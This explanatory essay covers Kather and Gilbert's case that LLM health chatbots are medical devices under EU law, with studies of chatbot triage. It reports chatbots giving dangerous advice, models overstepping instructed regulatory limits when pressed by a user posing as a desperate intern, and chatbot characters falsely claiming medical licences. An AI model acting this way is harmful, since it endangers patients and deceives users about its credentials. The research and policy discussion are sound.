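# Jakob Nikolas Kather and Stephen Gilbert on regulating medical language models as medical devices

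## The authors and the European law on medical software

Jakob Nikolas Kather and Stephen Gilbert argue that many health products built on large language models are medical devices under current law, and that regulators should treat them as such. A large language model (LLM) is an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. ChatGPT is the best-known product built on one. Kather and Gilbert do not oppose using LLMs in medicine, and they accept that some approval rules will have to change to let good products in.

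Jakob Nikolas Kather and Stephen Gilbert both work at TU Dresden in Germany. Gilbert is Professor for Medical Device Regulatory Science at the Else Kröner Fresenius Center for Digital Health, according to the university's press release *Dangerous chatbots* (2023). Kather is an oncologist and AI researcher who wrote a German textbook on AI for physicians. Their joint work includes *A future role for health applications of large language models* (Freyer, Wiest and colleagues, 2024), which argues for enforcement. Gilbert has also published closely related papers without Kather.

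*Policing the Boundary Between Responsible and Irresponsible Placing on the Market*, a comment by Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert (2025), includes a declaration of interests. Gilbert declared past or present consulting for the European Commission's research directorate and for several health companies and investors, including Flo, Thymia, Una Health and Ada Health. He also declared share options in Ada Health, which makes a symptom checker, and an unpaid role in the advisory group of a Commission study on the governance of medical devices. Some of these companies sell the kind of products covered by the rules he writes about.

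### How software becomes a medical device

The European Union regulates medical devices through the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), Regulation (EU) 2017/745. The MDR's definition covers any instrument, appliance, software or other article that the manufacturer intends for a medical purpose in humans, such as the diagnosis, prevention, monitoring, prediction, prognosis or treatment of disease. Because the definition depends on intended purpose and not on technology, a simple formula that calculates an insulin dose can be a device, and a very capable AI model need not be one.

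Whether software counts as a medical device depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions, in promotional material and in the clinical evaluation (the manufacturer's assessment of the evidence on safety and performance). The definition does not include what users actually do with the product. Because it does include advertising, a manufacturer that promotes an app as a diagnostic assistant takes a legal risk in relying on a disclaimer elsewhere. The MDR also covers free products supplied in the course of business. In doubtful cases, the European Commission can decide whether a product or category of products counts as a device.

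The MDR divides devices into four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III. Rule 11 of its Annex VIII determines the class of most software.

| Class | Software under Rule 11 |
|---|---|
| III | Informs decisions on diagnosis or treatment that could cause death or irreversible harm to health |
| IIb | Informs such decisions where they could cause serious harm or lead to surgery; monitors vital signs whose changes could mean immediate danger |
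| IIa | Informs other decisions on diagnosis or treatment; monitors other bodily processes |
| I | All other medical device software |

Software that helps someone reach a diagnosis therefore starts at class IIa. The Medical Device Coordination Group, made up of member-state representatives, published its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software* in 2019 and revised it in June 2025. The guidance helps manufacturers apply the rule but does not bind the courts.

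Manufacturers of devices in class IIa or higher need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation designated to assess devices. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality management system, from design to surveillance after sale. It also examines technical documentation, using samples for classes IIa and IIb, and checks whether the clinical evidence supports the stated use and the claims. If the manufacturer ran no clinical study, the notified body reviews the justification for not running one. A certificate lasts at most five years, during which the notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year, can visit unannounced, and must assess planned changes to the approved design or the intended use.

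The manufacturer, not a regulator, then affixes the CE marking, which declares that the device meets the applicable EU requirements. For class I software the manufacturer normally makes this declaration alone, but it must still manage risks, evaluate clinical evidence and report serious incidents. A hospital that builds a device and uses it only in-house is exempt from most of the MDR if, among other conditions, it can justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs.

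### A blood-pressure app and a general chatbot

An app that graphs blood-pressure readings entered by the user probably falls outside the MDR if its maker sells it as a wellness log. The MDR excludes wellness and fitness apps, as van Kolfschooten and Petročnik note in *Emerging shadow health systems* (2026). If the maker advertises the unchanged app as a way to monitor hypertension, this states a medical purpose, and the app is then a device, most likely in class IIa.

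Freyer and colleagues examined Health Tracker: BP Monitor, an app with a chatbot that suggests diagnoses. The Hong Kong company Z APPs released it on the Google Play store in June 2023, and a year later it had an estimated five million downloads or more. Its chat function, AI Doctor, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered five cartoon doctors, each labelled as an expert in a medical field. When first opened, the app displayed a disclaimer that it was no substitute for professional advice. Freyer and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it was a medical device, because its maker claimed a medical purpose for it.

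They also tested the app on three invented cases, with two reviewers playing the patients and two physicians judging the answers. In one case the user had just come off a long-haul flight and reported shortness of breath, anxiety, chest pain and nausea. The chatbot, in the role of an internist, suggested jet lag as the cause and recommended rest, fluids and light exercise. It never mentioned pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung that can kill, and the physicians judged that it should have sent the user for immediate medical attention. Three cases are too few to show how often the app goes wrong, but they show the kind of decision it informs, which is the basis for classifying software under Rule 11. The chatbot would put the app in at least class IIa, and the flight case supports a higher class.

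The same user could have asked ChatGPT the same question and received much the same answer. Yet a general-purpose chatbot whose maker claims no medical use is probably not a medical device. The clearest official statement of this comes from Britain, which is outside the EU but also considers the purpose a developer gives its product. The MHRA, the British medicines and devices regulator, wrote in *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) that general-purpose LLMs without medical claims are unlikely to qualify as medical devices, but that LLMs a developer adapts or directs towards medical purposes are likely to.

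This is the law's weakest point for protecting patients, since the traveller with chest pain faces the same risk in both cases. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik object that products doing similar work face different duties depending on what their makers declare, and that makers can use disclaimers and product descriptions to stay outside the MDR. OpenAI reports that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. In January 2026 the company launched ChatGPT Health in the United States. The product can draw on a user's medical records and health apps, but OpenAI still does not position it as a medical device. As of June 2026 the company had not offered it in the EU.

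Kather and Gilbert, with Ostermann, Freyer and colleagues, argue in *If a therapy bot walks like a duck* that LLMs with therapy-like functions should be regulated as medical devices. That wording bases the duty on what the software does rather than on what its maker says about it. This test is more demanding and harder to derive from the MDR's current definition.

### Why language models are hard to approve

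A maker that accepts its chatbot is a medical device will still struggle to get it certified. Freyer and colleagues cite variable output, hallucinations (plausible but false statements) and a lack of explainability as obstacles.

An LLM can answer the same question differently each time because it builds its reply piece by piece, usually drawing each piece at random from a range of likely continuations. Developers can switch off the randomness, but patients still describe the same pain in different words, and a small change of wording can change the advice. A program that measures a tumour will give the same measurement whenever it is run on the same scan, whereas testers of an LLM have to estimate how often its advice is wrong over many repeats and phrasings, and someone then has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

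Hallucination makes that rate hard for the user to see, because a false answer reads as fluently as a true one. The model has learned which text tends to follow which, and according to TU Dresden the approach has "no model of medical 'ground truth'". Poor explainability also makes the assessor's job harder, because nobody can yet reliably trace how a model got from a list of symptoms to a piece of advice. Asking the model for its reasons produces more generated text, which may not match the computation behind the answer.

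*Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* is about scope. The MDR requires a manufacturer to define, estimate, reduce and monitor the risks of its device. To do this, the manufacturer needs a reasonably clear idea of the limits of what the device does, but users can type any question into a free-text box. Even if a developer fine-tunes a general model for one medical task, the model keeps much of its general ability, including the ability to give advice that nobody tested. Freyer and colleagues make the related point that benchmarks are easier to design for a narrow task, because the developer can more easily tell what good performance would be.

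*Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that EU and UK rules require controlled change, meaning that the manufacturer must assess updates for risk and validate them. This is difficult in practice for a company that builds its product on someone else's model, because the supplier may alter or withdraw the model.

Better models can hallucinate less, and manufacturers can measure the improvement. But open-ended scope will probably remain an obstacle, because a more capable model can attempt more tasks, and the manufacturer has to test or block each one.

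### The 2023 paper in *Nature Medicine*

The argument started with a June 2023 paper, *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices*, by Stephen Gilbert, Hugh Harvey, Tom Melvin, Erik Vollebregt and Paul Wicks. Kather was not an author.

According to TU Dresden, the paper starts from the observation that most people look up their symptoms online before they see a doctor. Putting chatbots into search engines could make people trust the answers more, because chatbots imitate conversation, but the answers can be dangerous. The authors argued that almost every medical use of an LLM requires regulatory control in the EU and the US. American law exempts some decision-support software for clinicians if the clinician can review the basis of a recommendation, but the authors held that LLMs fail this condition because they are not explainable. They added that no LLM at the time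 combined explainability, low bias, predictability, correctness and verifiable outputs.

"Almost every medical use" is accurate if it means products that their makers offer for diagnosis or treatment, but not if it includes a general chatbot that people happen to ask about their health, as the blood-pressure example shows. By 2025 Freyer and colleagues, including Gilbert, were writing more cautiously that "some" LLM health applications would qualify as devices, especially those that support decisions by patients or clinicians.

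In a summary for DiMe's seminar *Large language model AI chatbots require approval as medical devices* (2023), the authors called the problem "an addressable challenge", and they did not call for a ban in the paper. They said developers should state a specific intended purpose, match their development work to the risk class, restrict what users can ask and what the model can answer, and run proper quality management throughout. These steps mainly address the problem of scope, by reducing the set of possible conversations until someone can test it. According to Freyer and colleagues, the authors also called in the paper for benchmarks and testing routes designed for LLMs, possibly with clinical trials, and for the final clinical decision to stay with a health professional. That last condition is hard to meet when people use an app alone at home.

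### The AI Act after the 2026 agreement

Since August 2024 the EU has also had a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, under one of the laws listed in the Act's first annex, and if that product needs a third-party assessment. The MDR is one of those laws, so a diagnostic chatbot in class IIa or above is high-risk, and its maker has to meet further requirements on matters such as data governance and bias.

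Industry tried to change this in 2026, when the EU began simplifying the Act. The trade association MedTech Europe wanted the AI requirements for devices to apply only through device law. MedTech Europe's *AI Act deal lands* (2026) reported on 7 May that negotiators had exempted industrial AI but refused to exempt medical devices. The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It moves machinery to the part of the annex where most of the Act does not apply directly, but does not move the MDR.

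The high-risk duties will apply to device makers from 2 August 2028, a year later than the original Act provided. A device on the market by then needs to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This exemption may not last long for LLM products, because developers often replace the underlying model.

The new regulation is also meant to spare manufacturers duplicate work. The notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, so that overlapping duties can be limited. Notified bodies will apply for designation by type of technology, with one code for generative AI and another for emerging technologies, including AI agents. A separate reform of the MDR, which the Commission proposed in December 2025, is still pending.

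All of this applies only if the product is a medical device. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik point out that if a health chatbot falls outside the MDR because its maker declares no medical purpose, it also falls outside the AI Act's high-risk rules for devices. The Act's remaining provisions ban deliberately manipulative systems and require providers to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but they do not require proof that the medical advice is sound.

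## Why they want existing rules enforced against unapproved health chatbots

Kather and Gilbert made their joint case for enforcement in *The Lancet Digital Health* in September 2024, in the article by Freyer and colleagues. The argument has four premises:

1. An application that gives laypeople specific advice on diagnosis or treatment is a medical device under EU and US law, so it needs approval.
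2. Companies already offer such applications without approval.
3. These applications put users at risk through misdiagnosis and unverified advice.
4. If regulators do nothing, harm to laypeople will force them to act late, and this will damage the prospects of LLMs as a source of medical advice for the public.

The authors conclude that regulators should enforce the existing law now and develop better-suited rules at the same time.

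The law has some ambiguities, but there are also clear cases of unapproved products on the market, according to *Safe use of large language models in medicine*, EKFZ for Digital Health's account of the article. Kather and Gilbert both work at the Dresden centre. Gilbert asked for suitable methods of evaluating LLM products and for enforcement against the clear cases. The article also hints that regulators might hesitate because large technology companies dominate the market.

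The prediction of a damaging late reaction by regulators is the least certain part of the argument. For it to come true, harm would have to become public enough to force regulators to act, and they would have to act so broadly that good products suffered too. The case for enforcement does not depend on this prediction, because protecting users is reason enough to apply a safety law. It mainly gives developers a reason to want enforcement too.

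Kather and Gilbert also consider LLM products difficult to approve. If no maker can get a certificate, enforcing the law amounts to banning these products until the rules change. The MHRA accepted this consequence in 2023, when it wrote that LLM-based devices may struggle to meet the requirements but are not exempt from them. The 2024 article suggested a more flexible approach, as Freyer and colleagues recalled in their 2025 comment: authorities could choose not to enforce the rules on some types of product. The US regulator already does this, under the name enforcement discretion, where there is little or no risk. Such discretion might cover a simple information service, but is unlikely to cover a chatbot that assesses chest pain.

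### Does giving medical advice make a chatbot a device?

The claim that specific medical advice makes an application a device holds for products offered for a medical purpose, such as AI Doctor, the chatbot in the blood-pressure app. It is doubtful for general-purpose chatbots sold without medical claims, which the MHRA considers unlikely to be devices. Hannah van Kolfschooten, in a commentary summarised by her research group, Law for Health and Life, says the regulatory status of general-purpose AI is unclear, even though people increasingly use it to summarise medical records and draft messages to patients.

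In December 2025 Kather and Gilbert addressed part of this gap in a paper on chatbots that act as therapists, written with Max Ostermann, Oscar Freyer and Falk Gerrik Verhees. They call for regulating such chatbots as medical devices because of documented harms, including suicides. Some chatbots pose as licensed clinicians, according to EKFZ for Digital Health's *Virtual companions, real responsibility*.

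They propose safeguards for general-purpose models. A chatbot should state clearly that it is not an approved mental health tool, should not impersonate a therapist, and should keep to basic, non-medical information. It should also recognise when a user needs professional support and point them to it. Simple, openly available tests could continuously check whether chatbots do this.

In effect, the maker of a general chatbot can either keep it from acting as a therapist or seek approval for a product that does. This is more practical than certifying all of ChatGPT. But ordinary conversation is hard to separate from therapy in a long chat, because a user who begins by complaining about work may end by asking how to cope with panic attacks.

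The same account from EKFZ for Digital Health covers a second paper, which Gilbert wrote with Mindy Nunez Duffourc and Verhees but without Kather. It is about AI characters, humanlike personas users can create from a general model with a few prompts. Duffourc says these characters often escape safety checks because the law does not class them as products.

OpenAI offers ChatGPT Health to help users understand test results, prepare for appointments and explore health strategies, but its announcement says the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment". Under a law that defines medical devices by their maker's stated purpose, that sentence may be enough to keep ChatGPT Health from counting as one.

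Quincy Martin and Alex Peile, a student fellow and a Harvard law student, argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that the disclaimer should not work in the United States. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices there, can infer a company's intent from any relevant source, including the product's design and what the company knows about how customers use it. Martin and Peile conclude that ChatGPT Health's intended use includes diagnosis, because people will predictably ask it for diagnoses and leaving out guardrails against this is a design decision.

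The argument is weakest where it infers intent from missing guardrails. A company can know about a use without intending it, and OpenAI also knows that people ask the ordinary ChatGPT about their symptoms. If that knowledge and a lack of guardrails were enough to make a chatbot a medical device, almost every general chatbot would be one. The argument also does not apply in the EU, where actual use does not count towards intended purpose.

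OpenAI's own description of the product may be better evidence. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, quote the company saying the product is designed to "recommend how urgently to encourage follow-ups with a clinician". Telling people with symptoms how soon to see a doctor is triage, and offering to do so suggests a medical purpose despite the disclaimer. Law360 reports that courts have barely considered such questions. Rachel Sher, a partner at the law firm Manatt, told the outlet that a court would have to decide whether a chatbot is intended to give actual medical advice or more general guidance.

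A model may not keep to its stated purpose, even when the statement is sincere. Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested this on the May 2024 versions of GPT-4 and Llama 3 in *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (2024). Under the FDA guidance of the time, decision-support software for clinicians lost its exemption from device law if it gave a specific diagnosis or treatment directive, or if it supported decisions in an emergency. The researchers told each model to stay within the exemption. They then asked it about preventive care, then about an emergency such as sepsis or stroke, and finally posed as a desperate intern who did not know what to do and needed help. They ran each of five clinical scenarios five times.

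Both models' final answers on preventive care stayed within the limits. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52% of Llama 3's exceeded them. After the intern's plea, the figures were 80% and 36%. Weissman and colleagues judged all the advice clinically appropriate, although their examples include Llama 3 suggesting aspirin for anaphylaxis and for an opioid overdose, and aspirin is not standard treatment for either.

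Both models are now old, so the numbers are weak evidence of how well current ones follow instructions. The test still shows why a regulator should not accept a line in a prompt as proof that a product stays within its stated purpose. It also shows that the limits themselves are awkward, because telling a bystander to give naloxone, the antidote to an opioid overdose, counts as device-like advice even though it can save a life.

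### Sixteen products without approval

Freyer, Wiest and Gilbert, this time without Kather, looked at what was on the market for their January 2025 comment. On 7 November 2024 they searched Google Play, Apple's App Store and the GPT Store, where OpenAI offers customised versions of ChatGPT. They also searched the web and added examples from their own files. They listed 16 products, none of them approved as a medical device in the EU or the US.

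| Listed use | Audience | Products |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom assessment and decision support | Laypeople | 6 |
| Interpretation of blood tests, with clinical guidance | Laypeople | 1 |
| Personal health assistance | Laypeople | 3 |
| Health information | Laypeople | 1 |
| Decision support | Clinicians | 3 |
| Documentation and routine tasks | Clinicians | 2 |

Not all 16 products necessarily broke the law. A tool that writes up clinical notes and the World Health Organization's health information assistant, both on the list, might not need approval. The US exemption for clinicians' software might cover some of the others. The strongest cases are the seven products that assess symptoms or interpret blood tests for laypeople. These seven are enough to show that unapproved products were on the market, but the authors call their list a selection, so it doesn't measure how common such products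 are.

They examined one of the seven, Health Tracker: BP Monitor, as an extreme example. On several dates in 2023 and 2024, it ranked among the 50 most popular free health and fitness apps on Google Play in the EU's five largest countries. Users rated it 4.4 out of 5 on average. Each message to its AI Doctor cost two credits, part of a game-like design that the authors believe encourages people to rely on the app too much.

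Besides mistaking possible signs of a lung clot for jet lag, the chatbot failed the other two invented cases. It advised a user whose chest pain got worse on the stairs to make an appointment with a cardiologist, but the reviewing physicians thought the user needed immediate medical attention. Another user had lost a sister to cancer, carried the same gene and wrote that they couldn't take it any more. The chatbot offered sympathy and recommended asking a health professional about genetic testing, but it did not respond to the signs of a mental health crisis.

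The app's download figure includes people who only wanted to record their blood pressure. The example therefore shows that many people had easy access to an unapproved chatbot offering diagnoses, but not how many consulted it.

Because the app's maker is in Hong Kong, European regulators may find it easier to act through the app store. Freyer and colleagues argue that stores already have a legal duty to stop supplying unsafe medical apps. They add that most suppliers of commercial LLMs restrict medical advice in their terms of use, which would give them grounds to cut off such an app too. But removing the app protects people only if they don't switch to something just as unreliable, and the obvious substitute is a general chatbot.

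### How laypeople fare with chatbots

The best evidence on this comes from a randomised study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them to name possible conditions and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

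When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. They chose the right action about as often as the control group but named relevant conditions less often.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16, the user's first message left out important information. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

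The study undercuts the claim that chatbots help, but it does not show that they led people to worse decisions about seeking care than their usual sources did. The models tested, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are far behind current ones, and a newer model may be better at asking for missing details. But more medical knowledge alone would not have closed the gap, because the models could already identify nearly all the conditions. Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how well people would do with the chatbots, so a regulator would have to require tests with members of the public to find out whether a chatbot is safe for them.

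Soon after ChatGPT Health launched, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 variations. In clear emergencies, 33 of its 64 answers (52%) recommended care that was not urgent enough. Those 64 answers covered only two emergencies, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood), and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test on stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection (a tear in the body's main artery), none of its 128 answers contained this error. The product seems to recognise textbook emergencies but miss some in which the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

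Its warnings for suicidal users were inconsistent. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers when the case described only symptoms, and in none when it also included normal test results. The researchers made the product choose one of four levels of urgency, so a real conversation might produce more qualified advice. OpenAI may also have changed the product since. Still, the team's conclusion was close to Kather and Gilbert's, though it is based mainly in New York and has no link to Dresden. It concluded that consumer health AI may warrant safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do.

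Other tests from 2026 had mixed results. In *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage*, which used Japanese cases, a general-purpose LLM repeatedly failed to recommend urgent action when symptoms required it. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, all the models almost always answered high-urgency questions with a clear referral. The choice of cases may explain much of the difference, since even one product, ChatGPT Health, did very well on one set of emergencies and badly on another. Research on whether disclaimers protect users is also inconclusive. Some earlier work suggests they barely affect behaviour, but another study found that people who heard one were more likely to contact a health professional.

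There is less evidence from actual use. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot* (2026) covers jAImes, a patient foundation's chatbot for information about Parkinson's disease. An automated review rated most conversations favourably, but the chatbot's emergency protocol failed to respond to one explicitly suicidal user. The foundation had released jAImes without a formal validation study, and the researchers acknowledge that monitoring after release cannot undo such a failure.

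These studies support the premise that chatbots can give laypeople dangerous advice. But none of them counts injuries or tests the small unapproved apps on the 2025 list, so they don't show how much harm enforcement would prevent.

### What regulators have done

In a January 2025 comment, Freyer and colleagues found no evidence that regulators in the EU or the US had enforced the rules against an unapproved LLM health application. In May 2026, Jenna Becker, a lawyer at Akin, still reported seeing no FDA enforcement against medical chatbots and no specific guidance on them, in *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down*. No European case appears to have become public since the 2025 comment, though a national authority could have settled one quietly.

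The nearest American example is the FDA's August 2025 warning letter, *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc*. The company's app used AI to assess how older people walk and to look for early signs of Alzheimer's disease in their gaze. The company had registered the app as exercise-measuring equipment and falsely advertised it as "FDA Approved". The FDA quoted the company's website to show that the app was meant for diagnosis, and asked the company to stop distributing it for that use. Nothing in the letter suggests that the app was an LLM chatbot, but the case supports Kather and Gilbert's view that regulators can already act when a maker openly claims a medical purpose.

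American states have used other laws against chatbot companies. According to HLC's *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care*, Kentucky's attorney general took action in January 2026 against a major provider of companion chatbots, partly because some of the chatbots allegedly gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. On 1 May Pennsylvania sued Character.AI, whose users create and talk to AI characters, accusing it of practising medicine unlawfully. Becker reports that one character told a state investigator it was licensed to practise medicine in Pennsylvania and gave an invalid licence number.

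Such a lawsuit avoids the dispute over intended purpose because it depends on what the chatbot told a user. It can stop a chatbot from posing as a doctor, but unlike device law, it does not require anyone to test the advice before release.

The broad backlash that the 2024 article predicted has not happened in the US. Martin and Peile count more than 200 state laws in this area, but describe them as narrow and mostly concerned with transparency, consumer protection and child safety. Utah has even allowed a pilot in which AI renews routine prescriptions on its own, although the state's medical licensing board has reportedly recommended suspending it.

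The FDA is still working out its rules. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. It received hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026) in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* Kather and Gilbert wanted regulators to enforce existing rules while such work continued. But in the 2025 comment, Freyer and colleagues conceded that regulators are unlikely to move against bad actors until the public and politicians have confidence in the rules.

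## Language models as curators of medical information

Kather and Gilbert have also described a kind of LLM product that they expect regulators to approve more readily. The model works with a checked source of medical knowledge instead of answering from what it learned in training, and a clinician reviews the result. They proposed this in April 2024 with Aidan Hogan, a computer scientist at the University of Chile, in the *npj Digital Medicine* comment *Augmented non-hallucinating large language models as medical information curators*.

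Kather and Gilbert want medical information to be recorded in a form that different computer systems can use. Doctors' notes are easy for colleagues to understand but hard for software to interpret. One doctor writes "cold" where another writes "acute rhinitis" or "acute viral respiratory infection". "Cold" can also describe a body temperature or the weather, or be part of another condition's name, such as cold sores or cold agglutinin disease. A program that searches records for respiratory infections has to find the acute rhinitis but ignore a mention of cold hands. When systems can't exchange such information reliably, staff spend longer on documentation.

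Medicine already organizes information with ontologies and knowledge graphs. An ontology is an agreed set of concepts with definitions, and SNOMED CT, a leading ontology, defines clinical terms. A knowledge graph is a database of entities joined by labelled relations. For example, the relation "has symptom" might link "COVID-19" to "fever". Software can query these graphs, and many include rules that let it deduce further facts. But knowledge graphs handle the variety of ordinary language poorly, and Gilbert and colleagues concede that these graphs are inflexible and sometimes gross simplifications.

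LLMs handle ordinary language well but have no store of checked facts. Kather and Gilbert therefore want to pair them with a checked source and use the LLM as a curator. The LLM translates free text into fixed codes and back, structures what it finds, and retrieves information from the checked source. It isn't meant to supply the medical facts itself. A clinician then signs off. Kather had already co-written a 2023 paper titled *Large language models should be used as scientific reasoning engines, not knowledge databases*.

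### Three ways to combine a model with a graph

The first is to have the LLM build or extend the graph from text, as researchers have done for graphs about food and health. This avoids the slow work of building graphs by hand and the mistakes made by the people who write the rules. But the LLM can also misread its sources, and unless somebody checks the graph, those errors will look like established knowledge.

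A graph can also be used for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches material from an outside source and gives it to the LLM to base its answer on. Software looks up the relevant facts in the graph and adds them to the prompt. It can also compare a finished answer with the graph, or show the user which facts support the answer.

In the closest combination, the two work on the same task and exchange results. The paper's examples include a system for answering medical questions and SapBERT, which combines a language model trained on the research database PubMed with a large medical vocabulary.

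Most RAG systems use embeddings instead of a graph. They convert each passage of text into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then fetch the passages closest to the question. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that this was the leading area of research, but they prefer graphs because text retrieval does not yet provide a verifiable "model of truth". Each link in a graph is one definite claim that software can look up, whereas the LLM has to interpret a passage of text.

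They also suggest making a graph for each patient. An LLM would convert the old records into the graph once, and software could then check new notes against it without processing the whole history again, which would save energy.

### One patient note, step by step

Suppose a family doctor writes: "Cold for 5 days, no fever. Feels cold at night. On warfarin. Mother has asthma. Wants ibuprofen." A curator system could handle the note as follows, though errors are possible at every step.

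1. **Extraction.** The LLM picks out the separate statements. It might lose the "no" before "fever", or record the mother's asthma as the patient's.
2. **Coding.** The LLM matches each statement to a term in SNOMED CT. The first "cold" is acute rhinitis and the second is a sensation. If the model swaps them, an automatic check for invalid codes won't notice, because both codes exist.
3. **Storage.** Software adds the coded facts to the patient's graph. Any mistake from the first two steps now becomes part of the history that later doctors see.
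4. **Retrieval.** Software asks a general medical graph about warfarin and ibuprofen, and finds that taking them together raises the risk of bleeding. It finds nothing if the LLM missed the warfarin or the graph lacks that link.
5. **Writing.** The LLM drafts a summary with a warning for the doctor. It can still leave the warning out or add something the graph does not contain.
6. **Sign-off.** The doctor compares the draft with the note, or approves it without reading it.

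Developers have already built systems for the early steps. In *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one called Infherno, which turns free-text notes into a standard record format and checks them against terminologies such as SNOMED CT. They report that such systems have difficulty following complex record formats, and that clinical notes are full of shorthand and unstated knowledge.

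The graph helps most with retrieval and with checking the draft. It helps much less with extraction and coding, which depend on how well the LLM interprets the note. "Non-hallucinating" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, and the authors concede that the combination "may still result in important inaccuracies". They propose labelling each item by reliability so that the clinician knows what to verify by hand. That would help with the sixth step, provided the system can identify which items are uncertain.

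### The authors' comparison

Gilbert and colleagues compare LLMs and knowledge graphs on twelve properties and judge whether combining them would help. These are the most important rows:

| Property | LLM alone | Knowledge graph alone | Do they complement each other? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | High | None | Yes |
| Lack of explanation or sources | High | Low | Yes |
| Varying answers | High | Low | Yes |
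| Outdated information | High | Neutral | No |
| Bias | High | Neutral | No |
| Ease of use | High | Low | Yes |
| Interpreting context | Limited to moderate | None | Yes |
| Suitable medical information tasks | Low-risk only | Only those that need no reasoning about context | Yes, potentially for moderate-risk tasks that need such reasoning |

The entries are the authors' assessments and are not based on an experiment. "None" for hallucination in a graph is true only in the sense that a database returns what it holds, which may include false statements an LLM put there. The authors recommend the combination particularly for tasks where accuracy and bias control are critical, but the table shows no gain on bias.

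The last row matters most for regulation because it implies that an LLM working alone should not handle even moderate-risk tasks. That would rule out the symptom-checking chatbots that Kather and Gilbert want regulators to act against. But "moderate risk" is not a class in the MDR, and the authors do not say which tasks it covers.

Kather and Gilbert acknowledge that some researchers doubt LLMs can ever have a medical use, while others expect LLMs alone, with more data or specifically medical training, to become accurate enough for automated documentation and even medical decisions. They also concede that reviving an older technology may look naive, and that text retrieval may become accurate and repeatable enough to remove the advantage of graphs.

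### Tests of retrieval

Text retrieval has since done well where good guidelines exist. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) put 130 neurology questions to three models from Perplexity that search the web before answering. They asked each question four times with the whole web available and four times with the search limited to two sites, those of the American Academy of Neurology and its journals. Neurologists rated each answer correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which set-up had produced it.

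| Model | Correct, open web | Correct, two sites only |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60% | 78% |
| Sonar-Pro | 80% | 88% |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81% | 89% |

This is good evidence for the general idea behind the curator role, because only the permitted sources changed. The weakest model improved most. In the two stronger models, the share of plainly wrong answers hardly changed, so the improvement came mainly from turning inaccurate answers into correct ones. The test also favoured the restricted search, because the researchers had taken the questions from the Academy's own guidelines, whereas a doctor with an unusual case does not know in advance which website holds the answer.

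Finding the right passage is itself difficult. Zhang, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset*, tested each stage of a system on 109 questions that patients or carers might ask. The best search method found on average 93% of the relevant documents within its first seven results. Its score fell to 83% for picking out the relevant paragraphs from those documents, and to 72.5% for single sentences. An LLM also sorted the questions by risk before any search. It recognised every question that the system should decline, but was right about only 65% of the others. That LLM was GPT-3.5-Turbo, which is long obsolete, so the sorting result is weak evidence about current systems. The search figures are more useful, because a newer LLM still can't use a passage that the search failed to find.

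In *Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Clinical Decision Support*, a study of inherited immune disorders, retrieval did not fix the models' overconfidence either, though it helped them sort the disorders into classes. The researchers want to explore alternatives next, including graphs. None of these three studies compares a graph with plain text, so they support giving LLMs a controlled source but don't show that the source should be a graph.

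The expectation that LLMs will handle difficult medical reasoning on their own has meanwhile gained support. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which works through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. Microsoft AI reports in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) that the system was right on 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

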